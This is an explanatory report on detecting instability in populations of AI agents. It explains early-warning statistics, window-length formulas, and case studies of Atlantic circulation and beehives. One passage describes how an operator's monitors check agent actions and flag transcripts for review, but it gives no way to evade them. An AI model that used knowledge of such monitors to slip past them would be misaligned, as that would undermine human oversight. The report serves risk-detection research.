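# Data requirements for detecting instability in machine-speed agent ecosystems

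## What an early warning is computed from

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as calling software tools, sending messages, or placing orders. An agent ecosystem is a population of agents whose actions affect one another, and it usually has several operators.

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent asks five suppliers' pricing agents for quotes on a bearing. The pricing agents adjust their quotes to recent orders and to one another's prices. The purchasing agents of this manufacturer and its rivals order early when quotes rise. One day a late shipment leads one supplier's agent to raise its price by 2%. Some buyers order early, the other suppliers' agents register more demand, and they raise their prices too. On most days this loop is weak and prices settle back within minutes. If the agents react more strongly to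 one another, the effect of the same late shipment takes longer to fade. Past a certain strength of reaction it does not fade, and quotes and orders push each other up until a budget runs out or a person steps in.

An agent ecosystem can become unstable even when no single agent is faulty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers such failures under a separate heading, "multi-agent stability", and attributes them to coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades between agents.

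Agent populations are already large. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to Soni's September 2026 Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 370 a second. These figures cover only one company's agents.

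Warning of instability in such a population requires an indicator, which is a number computed from the population's records that changes before the instability sets in. The recorded quantity used to compute it is called the observable, such as the average quote, the count of open orders, or tool calls per second.

### A ball in a flattening bowl

The best-understood indicators measure how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances. When a steep bowl is tapped at random, a ball inside it rolls back to the bottom at once. If the bowl slowly flattens while the taps stay the same, the ball travels further from the centre and takes longer to return, until the bottom is flat and nothing pulls it back. This gradual slowing of recovery is called critical slowing down. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) uses the same analogy for tipping points such as the collapse of a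 fishery. In the bearing market, the ball's position is the average quote, and the taps are late shipments and odd orders.

The control parameter is the slowly changing condition that flattens the bowl. Here it would be how strongly the agents react to one another, which might rise as more firms hand their purchasing to agents. The relaxation time is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. If a quote that starts 2 euros above normal has fallen to 74 cents above normal after three minutes, the relaxation time is three minutes.

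An outsider can rarely disturb a market on purpose and time its recovery. But random disturbances happen anyway, and two statistics computed from ordinary records rise when the system recovers from them more slowly. Variance, the mean squared distance from the average, rises because the system strays further. Lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the one before it, rises because the system is still close to where it was at the previous measurement.

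Both are easy to calculate by hand. Suppose the average quote, taken once a minute for ten minutes, is 52, 53, 51, 49, 48, 47, 49, 50, 51 and 50 euros.

- The mean is 50, so the deviations from it are 2, 3, 1, −1, −2, −3, −1, 0, 1 and 0.
- For the variance, square the deviations and add them: 4 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 30. Divide by ten, and the variance is 3.
- For the lag-1 autocorrelation, multiply each deviation by the next one and add the products: 6 + 3 − 1 + 2 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 19. Divide by the same 30, and the result is 0.63.

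If the same ten quotes came in another order, say 52, 50, 49, 47, 51, 51, 53, 48, 50, 49, the variance would still be 3, but the autocorrelation would drop to −0.07. Autocorrelation therefore can't be computed from a record that keeps the values but loses their order. If disturbances die away exponentially, the original autocorrelation of 0.63 also gives the relaxation time, which is minus one minute divided by the natural logarithm of 0.63, or about 2.2 minutes.

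Ten values are far too few for a reliable estimate. Even in a series with no memory, autocorrelation estimates from ten values scatter around zero by about 0.3 either way. The estimation window, which is the stretch of record used to compute one value of an indicator, has to be much longer in practice. An analyst slides the window along the record, recomputes both statistics at each step and raises an alarm if they keep rising. The time between the alarm and the event is the lead time.

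How steeply should they climb? Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, write out the standard case, a saddle-node bifurcation, in which the bottom of the bowl and its rim merge and the resting place disappears. If the control parameter is at distance *d* from its critical value, the recovery rate is 2√*d*. The relaxation time is the inverse of that, the variance is proportional to it, and the autocorrelation between measurements one time unit apart is e^(−2√*d*). For weak noise the formulas give these values:

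| Distance *d* from the tipping point | Relaxation time | Variance, relative to the first row | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 10 | 0.82 |

The square root shortens the lead time. A system can cover three quarters of the way to the tipping point while its relaxation time only doubles, and most of the increase comes at the very end. By then the system is so weakly stable that an ordinary disturbance may push it out of its current state before it reaches the tipping point, a problem that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen compare to a race against the clock.

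The method also assumes that random disturbances are much faster than the recovery, and that the recovery is much faster than the drift of the control parameter. A market that recovers in minutes would satisfy both conditions if orders arrived every second and the agents' habits shifted over weeks. A software update that changed thousands of agents overnight could break the second condition.

### Counting what each event sets off

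Some failures are cascades of separate events, unlike a price that fluctuates around an average. For example, one agent passes on a faulty instruction, several others act on it, and each of their actions prompts more. The natural indicator for such cascades is the branching ratio, the mean number of further events that one event directly triggers.

At a branching ratio of 0.5, 100 events trigger 50 more, then 25, then 12 or 13, and the cascade dies out after about 200 events. At a ratio of 1 or above, a cascade can sustain itself. At 1.2, for example, the same 100 events trigger 120, then 144, then 173, and the numbers keep growing. Below 1, each original event leads on average to a cascade of 1/(1 − *r*) events, including itself, where *r* is the ratio. That is 2 events at 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, so a small rise close to 1 adds far more events than the same rise lower down.

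The usual model for such data is the Hawkes process. Events arrive at a constant background rate μ, and every past event, at time *tᵢ*, temporarily adds φ(*t* − *tᵢ*) to the rate at time *t*. The area under φ is the branching ratio. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) fits the model to company failures, and *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026) fits it to seizures. The seizure study also interprets the ratio as the share of events that other events triggered, which is 100 of the 200 events in the example with a ratio of 0.5.

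Events can cluster without triggering one another, and this inflates the estimate. The bankruptcy study adjusts its series for the economic cycle, whose effects could otherwise be mistaken for contagion between firms. Purchasing agents that all start work at nine in the morning would cause the same problem.

### Transitions that give no such signal

Systems can tip for reasons other than a gradual loss of stability, and *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists several types of tipping by cause. In noise-induced tipping, the state remains stable, but an unusually large random fluctuation carries the system out of it. In shock-induced tipping, the system is pushed out by a single abrupt disturbance, such as a cloud provider failure that cuts thousands of agents off from the same tool at once. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the system to follow,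 although a slower change to the same end point might have been harmless. Phase-induced tipping is more likely at one point in a recurring cycle than at others.

A shock or a chance fluctuation can tip a system without a gradual loss of stability beforehand. The record then contains no warning trend, and a longer or more finely sampled record does not help. Rate-induced tipping also involves no loss of stability, as *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) points out.

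Researchers have argued over noise-induced transitions, because records that end in one do sometimes show rising variance and autocorrelation. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) selects the few hundred of 20,000 simulated runs that happened to stray far from their resting state, and finds the same pattern in them, even in systems that have only one stable state and so cannot shift to another. Any large excursion produces the pattern, which lasts only as long as the excursion. Anyone who searches the logs of a known crash should therefore expect to find a similar pattern, whether or not it could have served as a warning.

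In some systems, variance and autocorrelation fall as collapse approaches. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) describes a bowl that gets narrower instead of flatter. Its walls steepen, so the ball returns faster and both statistics fall, but the rim is now closer. In their model, a bowl half as wide has the same escape statistics as the original with time running four times as fast. They simulated 5,000 populations of a species that loses territory to a competitor and dies out below a threshold size. Both variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, and every population had collapsed by time 871. An analyst who looked for rises in these statistics as the warning would have concluded that the species was becoming safer. Titus and colleagues add that a bowl can flatten and narrow at the same time, and the two effects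 may then cancel.

False alarms can also occur. If late shipments begin to arrive in clusters, the autocorrelation of bearing prices rises even though the market recovers as fast as before. This is spurious slowing down, caused by noise whose character changes over time. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* treats it as the sharpest available test of any theory of early warning.

So an analyst needs some idea of the mechanism before choosing an indicator. *Early warning signals* (2013) argued that it was too early to apply the standard methods to new systems, where a saddle-node bifurcation is only one of many possible mechanisms. Agent ecosystems are very new. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes research on their systemic risks as just beginning, and it uses scenarios, such as trading agents that herd in an electricity market, rather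 than measurements from running systems.

### Has anyone computed one for AI agents?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a warning of this kind for a population of deployed agents, though an operator could be computing one privately. Several pieces of work come close.

*Human Values Matter* (2026) uses autocorrelation to test whether the values of language-model agents move a community towards a tipping point. The communities are simulated, with 100 initial residents in the larger runs, so the experimenters can record whatever they like, unlike an observer of real firms' agents.

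The closest thing to a field measurement of the branching ratio comes from Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 and lets only AI agents post. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) analysed 223,317 comments from its first week. Among other things, it measured the mean number of direct replies at each depth of a thread, which is closely related to the branching ratio. Most comments received no reply, and the replies that came typically arrived within seconds. Threads were mostly a single layer of reactions to the original post, and branching theory associates such shallow trees with a ratio below 1. However, the analysis was retrospective and covered a week with no collapse to predict, and Eziz cautions that the platform's ranking or moderation could produce the same pattern.

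Companies mostly monitor individual systems or actions. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) treats variance as a main signal, but for judging how consistently one agentic system performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic uses one monitor to check every agent action before execution and another to flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, of which about 50 go to people. The company also intends this arrangement to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. However, it covers one operator and produces suspicious transcripts, and the published description mentions no statistic for the stability of the whole agent population. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that developers have published for agents, leaves early indicators of agent-caused stress in markets and payment systems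 to future work.

A usable warning depends on four things about the data:

1. **How often, and for how long?** With a relaxation time of 2.2 minutes, hourly quotes have an autocorrelation of practically zero. If the relaxation time grew fivefold, it would still be below 0.01, and the slowing down would go unnoticed. A window that is too short has the opposite fault and produces trends out of noise.
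2. **Which observable?** Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that if a recorded quantity consists mostly of fluctuations unrelated to the weakening part of the system, the signal stays hidden until tipping is very near.
3. **From which vantage point**, that is, from what place in the network of interactions? *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an organisation with 45 customer-service agents and three teams that monitor them separately, so that a pattern across the whole fleet can escape all three. Between organisations it is harder still. In open settings no platform sits between the participants, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that neither the vantage point nor anyone to run the monitoring exists by default.
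4. **In time for what?** The lead time has to exceed the response latency, the time from the warning to the moment an action takes effect. Ten minutes' notice might be enough for an automatic limit on orders, and would be useless to six firms that first had to agree on a phone call.

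## How often and for how long to sample: ocean circulation and beehives

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. Its collapse would severely affect the climate around the North Atlantic, so climate researchers have looked for early warnings. Continuous measurements of the flow began only in 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used a monthly reconstruction of sea-surface temperature in the subpolar North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. They also derived how long a record must be before a rise in variance or autocorrelation can be distinguished from chance. The derivation applies to any system that behaves like the ball in the flattening bowl, and would apply to the bearing market if prices there behave that way.

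### From the bowl to a window length

Close to the bottom, almost any bowl has the shape of a parabola, and the pull back to the centre is proportional to the distance from it. This gives the linear model

d*X* = −α(*X* − μ) d*t* + σ d*B*

where *X* is the recorded value, μ its resting level, α the recovery rate and σ d*B* a stream of small random disturbances. Statisticians call it the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The relaxation time is 1/α, the variance is γ² = σ²/2α, and the autocorrelation between measurements Δ*t* apart is ρ = e^(−αΔ*t*).

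An analyst never sees these true values, only estimates from a window of length *T*, and two windows give different estimates even when nothing has changed. For closely spaced measurements, the estimates scatter with these variances:

- estimated variance: 2γ⁴/(α*T*)
- estimated autocorrelation: 2αΔ*t*²/*T*

Taking the square root of the first and dividing by γ² gives a relative error of √(2/(α*T*)). The product α*T* is the number of relaxation times in the window, so a window of 100 relaxation times estimates the variance to within about 14%, and one of 200 to within 10%. The formula does not include the number of measurements because two measurements taken well within one relaxation time of each other carry almost the same information. A thousand such measurements may be little more informative than ten.

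Now let α₀ be the recovery rate during a stable baseline period and α the rate today. The variance should have risen by γ₀²(α₀/α − 1). Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen count the rise as detectable if it exceeds *q* times the sum of two standard errors, one for an estimate made today and one for an estimate made at baseline. With *q* = 1.645, a stable system triggers a false alarm in 5% of windows, and a system that has slowed to α escapes notice in 5%. Solving for *T* gives the window that the variance needs:

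*T* > 2*q*² [(α/√α₀ + α₀/√α) / (α₀ − α)]²

The same steps for the autocorrelation lead to:

*T* > 2*q*² [(√α₀ + √α) / (α₀ − α)]² / ρ₀²

Here ρ₀ is the baseline autocorrelation. It is near 1 when measurements are close together and falls as the interval between them grows, so coarse sampling lengthens the second window.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the same two inequalities in the preprint and the published version but treat the baseline differently. In the preprint, they assume that the baseline values are known, since one can in principle observe a stable system for as long as one likes. In the published version, they estimate the baseline, which is more realistic but adds uncertainty that the inequalities do not fully cover. The windows they give are therefore somewhat too short for anyone who has only a brief stable period to compare with.

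### When a warning is possible at all

A longer window gives a steadier estimate, but the system must not change much during it. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the usual advice to choose windows in which the mean, variance and autocorrelation stay roughly constant, and to repeat the analysis with several window lengths. In addition to the separation of time scales described earlier, the window must therefore last many relaxation times but end before the control parameter drifts much.

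The preprint lists four time scales that determine whether this works: the time left until the control parameter reaches its critical value, the speed at which it approaches that value, the window needed to detect a change, and the mean time until a chance fluctuation tips the system early.

For the Atlantic, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen scale the control parameter so that tipping occurs at 0. In their best fit, it rises steadily from −2.7 in 1924 and reaches 0 after 133 years. With a 50-year window, a rise in variance becomes detectable at about −1.2. At about −0.4, the mean wait for an early tip, one that happens before the parameter reaches 0, drops below 50 years, so the circulation may well collapse before the window is full. Variance can therefore serve as a reliable warning only between these two values, a band shaded green in their chart. In the best fit, the band runs from about 59 to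 about 20 years before the tipping point. By their formula, the mean wait for an early tip falls from several hundred thousand years at the start of the band to about 50 years at its end.

The fitted relaxation time is about four months, so the 50-year window covers about 150 relaxation times and the whole approach about 400. The control parameter moves through more than a third of its range within a single window. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen therefore subtract a straight-line trend from each window to keep the drift from being counted as extra variance.

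Both indicators rose above their baseline range around 1970, but the analysis assigns each estimate to the middle of its window, so the value for 1970 uses data up to 1995. Anyone running the same calculation as the data came in would have seen the warning 25 years later than the plotted date.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen put the tipping point at 2065 (95% range 2037 to 2109) in the published version and at 2057 (2034 to 2128) in the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that the 150-year record only "marginally" met the conditions for a warning, but the published abstract omits this. In *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, a reply to an earlier analysis by Boers, Chen and Tung (2023) object that the variance in such records rises artificially as ships and floats measure more of the ocean. They extend this concern to indices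 based on sea-surface temperature.

Complete data remove that problem, but a long record is still necessary. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports up to 250 years of warning in a simulation with a full climate model, after about 550 years of monitoring. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) describes a simulated collapse in another climate model and finds that the statistical warnings depend on which part of the record before tipping is analysed.

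### The same window in seconds

The inequalities also apply to machines if time is measured in relaxation times instead of years. Suppose the recovery rate has halved and the analyst uses the variance, with *q* = 1.645. The bracket in the first inequality is then 3.83/√α₀. Squaring it and multiplying by 2 × 1.645² gives 79/α₀, or 79 baseline relaxation times. That is 26 years in the Atlantic and 4 seconds for a population of agents that recovers in 50 milliseconds.

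The table repeats the calculation for other degrees of slowing. The second column shows what fraction of the distance to the tipping point the system has covered at each degree, based on the square-root rule for a saddle-node bifurcation.

| Recovery rate compared with baseline | Share of the way covered | Window, in baseline relaxation times | If relaxation takes 50 ms | If relaxation takes 10 minutes |
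|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 2,070 | 1.7 minutes | 14 days |
| 80% | 36% | 500 | 25 seconds | 3.5 days |
| 50% | 75% | 79 | 4 seconds | 13 hours |
| 25% | 94% | 49 | 2.4 seconds | 8 hours |
| 10% | 99% | 71 | 3.6 seconds | 12 hours |

An analyst who wants to detect a 10% drop in the recovery rate needs 26 times as much data as one who can wait until the rate has halved. For very large drops, the required window starts to grow again. The signal is larger, but the system has become so slow that a window of fixed length contains few independent fluctuations.

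Fast agents produce in seconds the statistical evidence that an ocean produces in decades, though how much warning remains depends on how quickly the control parameter is changing. But the relevant relaxation time is that of the recorded quantity, which can be much longer than any one agent's reaction time. If pricing agents answer within 50 milliseconds but buyers review their stocks once a day, quotes could still take days to settle.

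Speed also increases the number of false alarms. A day contains 21,600 windows of 4 seconds, so a 5% error rate would produce about 1,080 false alarms in a stable population. Reducing this to about one a day requires raising *q* to roughly 3.5, which lengthens the window from 4 seconds to 18. This assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution even far from the mean, which is doubtful for real data. If the baseline comes from a single stable window of the same length, keeping both error rates at 5% also requires longer windows, of about 105 relaxation times each instead of 79.

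Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that variance is a better indicator than autocorrelation, because when variance needs a 50-year window, autocorrelation needs about 75 years. According to their own inequality, this ranking comes from the monthly spacing of the data. Detecting a halved recovery rate from monthly data takes 34 years with autocorrelation and 26 with variance. With much denser measurements, autocorrelation would need only 21 years. An analyst who can sample agents many times per relaxation time therefore has no reason to adopt their preference for variance.

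### How far apart to measure

How dense is dense enough? Strey (2019), in *Estimation of Parameters from Time Traces originating from an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process*, worked this out for the same linear model. Let *x* be the spacing between measurements, in relaxation times. With a large number *N* of measurements, the relative error of the estimated relaxation time is

√(e^(2*x*) − 1) / (*x*√*N*)

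Measurements very close together repeat one another. Spacing them far apart makes them independent, but leaves hardly any of the correlation that reveals the relaxation time. Strey places the optimal interval between these extremes at 0.797 relaxation times. For a system that relaxes in 50 milliseconds, that is about one measurement every 40 milliseconds.

That spacing gets the most out of each measurement, which is a different aim from getting an answer soon. The formula gives the following requirements for a 10% error:

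| Spacing, in relaxation times | Measurements needed | Length of record, in relaxation times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20,200 | 202 |
| 0.1 | 2,210 | 221 |
| 0.5 | 690 | 344 |
| 0.797 | 620 | 490 |
| 2 | 1,340 | 2,680 |
| 5 | 88,100 | 440,500 |

Shortening the sampling interval from the optimal spacing to a tenth of a relaxation time cuts the wait by more than half but requires about three and a half times as many measurements. Sampling ten times more often than that cuts the wait by only another 9%. At very high sampling rates the error depends only on the length of the record, so the wait cannot fall below 200 relaxation times, or 10 seconds for the system that relaxes in 50 milliseconds.

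Coarse sampling fails much more abruptly. With five relaxation times between measurements, reducing the error to 10% takes more than 88,000 measurements, and any slowly changing system would change before the record was complete. Sampling too often is therefore safer than sampling too rarely. The problem eases a little if the system is slowing down, because its relaxation time grows while the sampling interval stays fixed.

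In practice, nobody knows the relaxation time beforehand. Strey suggests starting with a small sample at any fixed spacing, estimating the relaxation time from it and adjusting the spacing accordingly. He also warns against the common shortcut of fitting an exponential curve to the autocorrelation at many lags. In 1,000 simulated records, each 100 relaxation times long, the relaxation times from such fits scattered by 39%, but the reported error was only 1.6%. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values under which the observed record is most probable, gave estimates that scattered by 13%, with a reported error of 14%. An analyst who trusted the curve fit could easily mistake ordinary scatter for a sign that a population is approaching collapse.

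### Ten hives and one season

All these figures depend on the assumptions that the linear model holds and that the analyst records the right quantity. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested how much of this holds in a real system, the honeybee colony. They ask separately whether the system can undergo a transition that slows it down, whether the available data can reveal the slowing, and whether anyone can use it to predict which colonies will die.

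The answer to the first question was yes. In three published models, a healthy colony's stable size shrinks as foragers die faster, and it reaches zero at a critical death rate. This is a transcritical bifurcation, in which the colony declines gradually to zero rather than collapsing abruptly as it would in a saddle-node bifurcation. Recovery from disturbances slows down before both types of bifurcation.

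For the second question, the researchers ran 10,000-day simulations of the simplest model, with random disturbances, at ten death rates from safe to nearly critical. They computed variance and autocorrelation at each death rate, then used Kendall's τ to test whether the ten values of each rose in order. Kendall's τ compares the number of pairs of values that rise with the number that fall. They repeated this for records of different lengths and for readings taken 0.1 to 200 days apart.

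One year of data gave no lasting significant result at any spacing, even with ten readings a day. With longer records, both indicators became significant after about 1,600 days, provided that the readings were less than 100 days apart. Proverbio and colleagues point out that this period of about four years already exceeds the natural time scale of a colony. The 1,600 days is also the length of the record at each death rate, so observing one colony through all ten rates would take 16,000 days, or about 44 years.

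The field data came from two groups of five hives in northern Italy in 2018. Only one group received treatment against the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor*. A probe in the middle of each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. Temperature served as a substitute for bee counts, which are slow and disturb the colony. All five treated colonies survived, and four of the five untreated ones collapsed.

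Proverbio and colleagues removed seasonal trends and computed the indicators using only the data available at each point in time. They did this once with daily averages and once with the 20-minute readings. They scored each indicator by its area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well it separates collapsing from surviving colonies across all possible alarm thresholds. A perfect indicator scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

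| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum temperature | not tested | 0.48 |
| Spectral slope (weight of slow against fast fluctuations) | not tested | 0.50 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in hives that later collapsed, but they also rose in hives that survived. The plain average was the best indicator, though still not a good one. With only ten hives, a single colony could noticeably change any of these results, and Proverbio and colleagues use them to describe this dataset rather than to estimate how well the indicators would work elsewhere.

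With an AUC of 0.66, mean temperature would give a beekeeper unreliable alarms. At the threshold that best separated the two outcomes, the daily averages gave no lasting alarm for two of the infested hives. The 20-minute readings gave one for every hive, including all five treated hives. Some alarms came weeks before the hive's temperature pattern changed, so they might still help a beekeeper decide which colonies to inspect first. Lead times can't be calculated because the monthly bee counts don't show when each colony died.

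Each probe took up to 8,800 readings, but they covered only a single season. Strey's formula describes this limit. Sampling more often helps (the mean did better with 20-minute readings than with daily ones), but it cannot replace a longer record.

Several other things may have gone wrong. Mite damage may have raised the death rate too fast for the method, which assumes slow drift, and hive temperature sometimes stayed level while the colony shrank. The researchers also blame the noise, which was far from normally distributed and had a spectral slope close to 2, a sign of slow, correlated disturbances. The slope is weaker evidence than it looks, because the linear model produces the same value with perfectly fast disturbances when readings are much closer together than the relaxation time. Some of the jumps in variance and autocorrelation coincided with people handling the sensors, which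 explains them.

### Knowing the structure saves data

Variance and autocorrelation are popular because they require almost no knowledge of the system, but they need a long record. In *Early warning signals for critical transitions*, Lade and Gross (2011) use a method called generalised modelling, which needs fewer observations because it draws on what is known about the system's structure.

For a single population of size *X*, the model has only two parts, gains and losses:

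d*X*/d*t* = *G*(*X*) − *L*(*X*)

The analyst doesn't need the formula for gains or losses. At the resting point gains equal losses, and the recovery rate is the slope of the losses minus the slope of the gains. If losses react more strongly to a change in *X* than gains do, the system returns to rest. The tipping point is where the two slopes become equal.

In the bearing market, *X* could be the number of open orders. Suppose that each additional open order leads suppliers to fill 0.3 more orders a minute and nervous buyers to place 0.1 more. The recovery rate is the difference, 0.2 per minute, and the relaxation time is five minutes. If the buyers become more nervous and place 0.2 more instead, the recovery rate falls to 0.1 and the relaxation time doubles. An analyst with separate counts of orders placed and orders filled can estimate both slopes directly, instead of waiting for enough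 random fluctuations to accumulate in the total.

Lade and Gross first tried this on a simulated population that dies out when it falls below a certain size. They used just 15 observations of population size and births, and the estimated recovery rate fell clearly towards zero well before the tipping point.

Their second, harder test used a detailed simulation of a lake in which heavier fishing causes the predatory fish to collapse. They gave their method only year-end fish densities, annual catches, and rough values for natural mortality, reproduction and the supply of smaller fish from refuges. Their model also left out the young predators and everything that happens within a year, to imitate an analyst with imperfect knowledge. The warning was about as clear as one that other researchers had obtained from the variance of much denser data, though it may have come too early. When Lade and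 Gross computed the variance from the same yearly data, it rose only during or after the collapse.

The evidence is limited to simulations, including a third test on a food chain, in which one of the three estimated recovery rates was too noisy to use. The method also depends on a correct list of gains and losses, which a fishery biologist can usually write down. An analyst studying a population of agents could start from the permitted actions and the logs, but would miss any feedback that nobody had thought to include, such as buyers' agents that also watch one another's orders.

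## Choosing what to watch when most of the system is unseen

The ball in the bowl has a single position, but a market run by agents has thousands of changing quantities, including every supplier's price, every buyer's stock and every queue. An analyst can record only some of them. Many of the rest may show no warning sign as the market nears its tipping point, because a system with many variables usually loses stability in only one direction.

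Two pricing agents are enough to show why. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the distances of their prices from normal, in euros. Each agent corrects its own price at a rate of 1 per minute and also follows the other's with strength *c*:

d*x*₁/d*t* = −*x*₁ + *c* *x*₂

d*x*₂/d*t* = −*x*₂ + *c* *x*₁

Adding and subtracting the equations shows that the sum of the two prices recovers at the rate 1 − *c* and the gap between them at the rate 1 + *c*. If *c* rises from 0 to 0.9, the relaxation time grows from 1 minute to 10 for the sum but shrinks to about 32 seconds for the gap. At *c* = 1 the sum stops recovering, so the prices drift up or down together, although the gap between them still closes.

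If random disturbances hit both prices equally and independently, then between *c* = 0 and *c* = 0.9 the variance of their sum rises tenfold, the variance of a single price rises about fivefold, and the variance of the gap between them falls by almost half. Someone who recorded only the gap, perhaps to check whether the suppliers compete, would conclude that the market was becoming more stable.

A larger system has many such combinations of variables, called eigenvectors, each with its own recovery rate. The system tips when the lowest rate reaches zero, even if the others stay well above zero.

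*Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) reports collapses in fairly simple ecological models where the usual indicators gave no warning, and attributes this to the directions of the eigenvectors. In the two-supplier market, the indicators could also fail because of the disturbances. If every late shipment raised one price and lowered the other by the same amount, nothing would disturb the sum, so its slow recovery would not appear in the record. Boerlijst et al. conclude that predicting a collapse takes detailed knowledge of the approaching bifurcation, which people often gain only after the collapse.

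### How much a stable part can hide

Most recorded quantities are mixtures, like the single price above. In their 2026 paper, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen work out what happens when an observable *Z* combines a variable *X* that approaches a saddle-node bifurcation with an independent variable *Y* that stays stable. At distance *d* from the tipping point, the variance of *Z* is

Var(*Z*) = σ_X²/(4√*d*) + σ_Y²/(2β)

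where σ_X and σ_Y are the strengths of the disturbances as they appear in *Z*, and β is the recovery rate of *Y*. The first term grows without limit as *d* shrinks, and the second never changes. So the warning always comes eventually, but it may come very late.

Suppose the alarm goes off when the variance is 50% above its starting value, the level that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen mark in their chart. If a stable term starts at 10 and the growing term at 1, the total starts at 11 and the alarm goes off at 16.5, when the growing term has reached 6.5. Since the growing term is proportional to 1/√*d*, the remaining distance is then 1/6.5², or 2.4%, of the original. The table gives the same calculation for other mixtures, with the time left if the control parameter moves steadily and the whole approach takes 100 days.

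| Stable term at the start, relative to the growing term | Share of the way covered at the alarm | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 44 days |
| 1 | 75% | 25 days |
| 10 | 97.6% | 2.4 days |
| 100 | 99.96% | 54 minutes |

These are best cases because they assume that the analyst knows the true variance and that no chance fluctuation tips the system early. With a stable term of 10, halving the recovery rate raises the total variance only from 11 to 12, or 9%. An estimate from a window of 100 relaxation times of the stable part has a scatter of about 14%, which would hide that rise.

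The mixture also distorts estimates of the remaining distance. An analyst who mistakes *Z* for *X* will match a 50% rise to the first row of the table and conclude that 44% of the distance remains, whatever the mixture is. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that this error always makes the system look further from tipping than it is. They also warn against treating the absence of a signal as evidence of safety.

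Logging changes instead of levels can also hide an approaching tipping point. In a version of the model with inertia, the variance of the position grows without limit as the tipping point nears, but the variance of the speed stays constant. In the simpler linear model, the change between closely spaced measurements has a variance of about σ²Δ*t*, which doesn't depend on the recovery rate. A log of price changes every second would therefore be a poor observable unless the analyst added the changes back up.

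### Four nodes out of a hundred

An analyst who can't watch every agent has to decide how many to watch and which ones. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, tested this choice on simulated oscillators that fall into step with one another. Agents that poll the same service on separate schedules might also fall into step, and their requests would then arrive all at once.

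Their model is a noisy version of the Kuramoto model, the standard description of synchronization. Each oscillator moves round a circle, and its phase θᵢ changes according to

dθᵢ/d*t* = ωᵢ + (*K*/⟨*k*⟩) Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) + noise

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's own speed, *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if oscillators *i* and *j* are linked and 0 if they aren't, and ⟨*k*⟩ is the mean number of links per oscillator. Kato and Masuda raised the control parameter, the coupling strength *K*, until synchrony, on a scale from 0 to 1, had risen a fifth of the way from its initial value to 1. They counted that point as the transition.

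They used nine networks. Three were artificial, with 100 nodes each, and six came from real data on bats, house finches, windsurfers, schoolboys, hall residents and jazz bands, with 43 to 217 nodes. They monitored about ln *N* nodes out of *N*, which here means three to five, and compared three indicators:

- the average synchrony among the monitored nodes
- the variance of that synchrony over time
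- the variance of each node's phase around its own average rotation, averaged over the monitored nodes

An automatic detector then had to raise an alarm before the transition. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) introduced this detector, TIPMOC. It fits both a straight line and an accelerating curve to the indicator and raises the alarm when the curve fits clearly better three times in a row. The table shows the percentage of 900 simulations in which TIPMOC raised the alarm in time.

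| Monitored nodes | Average synchrony | Variance of synchrony | Variance of phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best nodes, ranked near the transition | 90 | 1 | 100 |
| Best nodes, ranked halfway to it | 56 | 2 | 88 |
| Nodes with the most links | 76 | 5 | 91 |
| Nodes with the fewest links | 9 | 0 | 35 |
| Random nodes | 38 | 2 | 82 |

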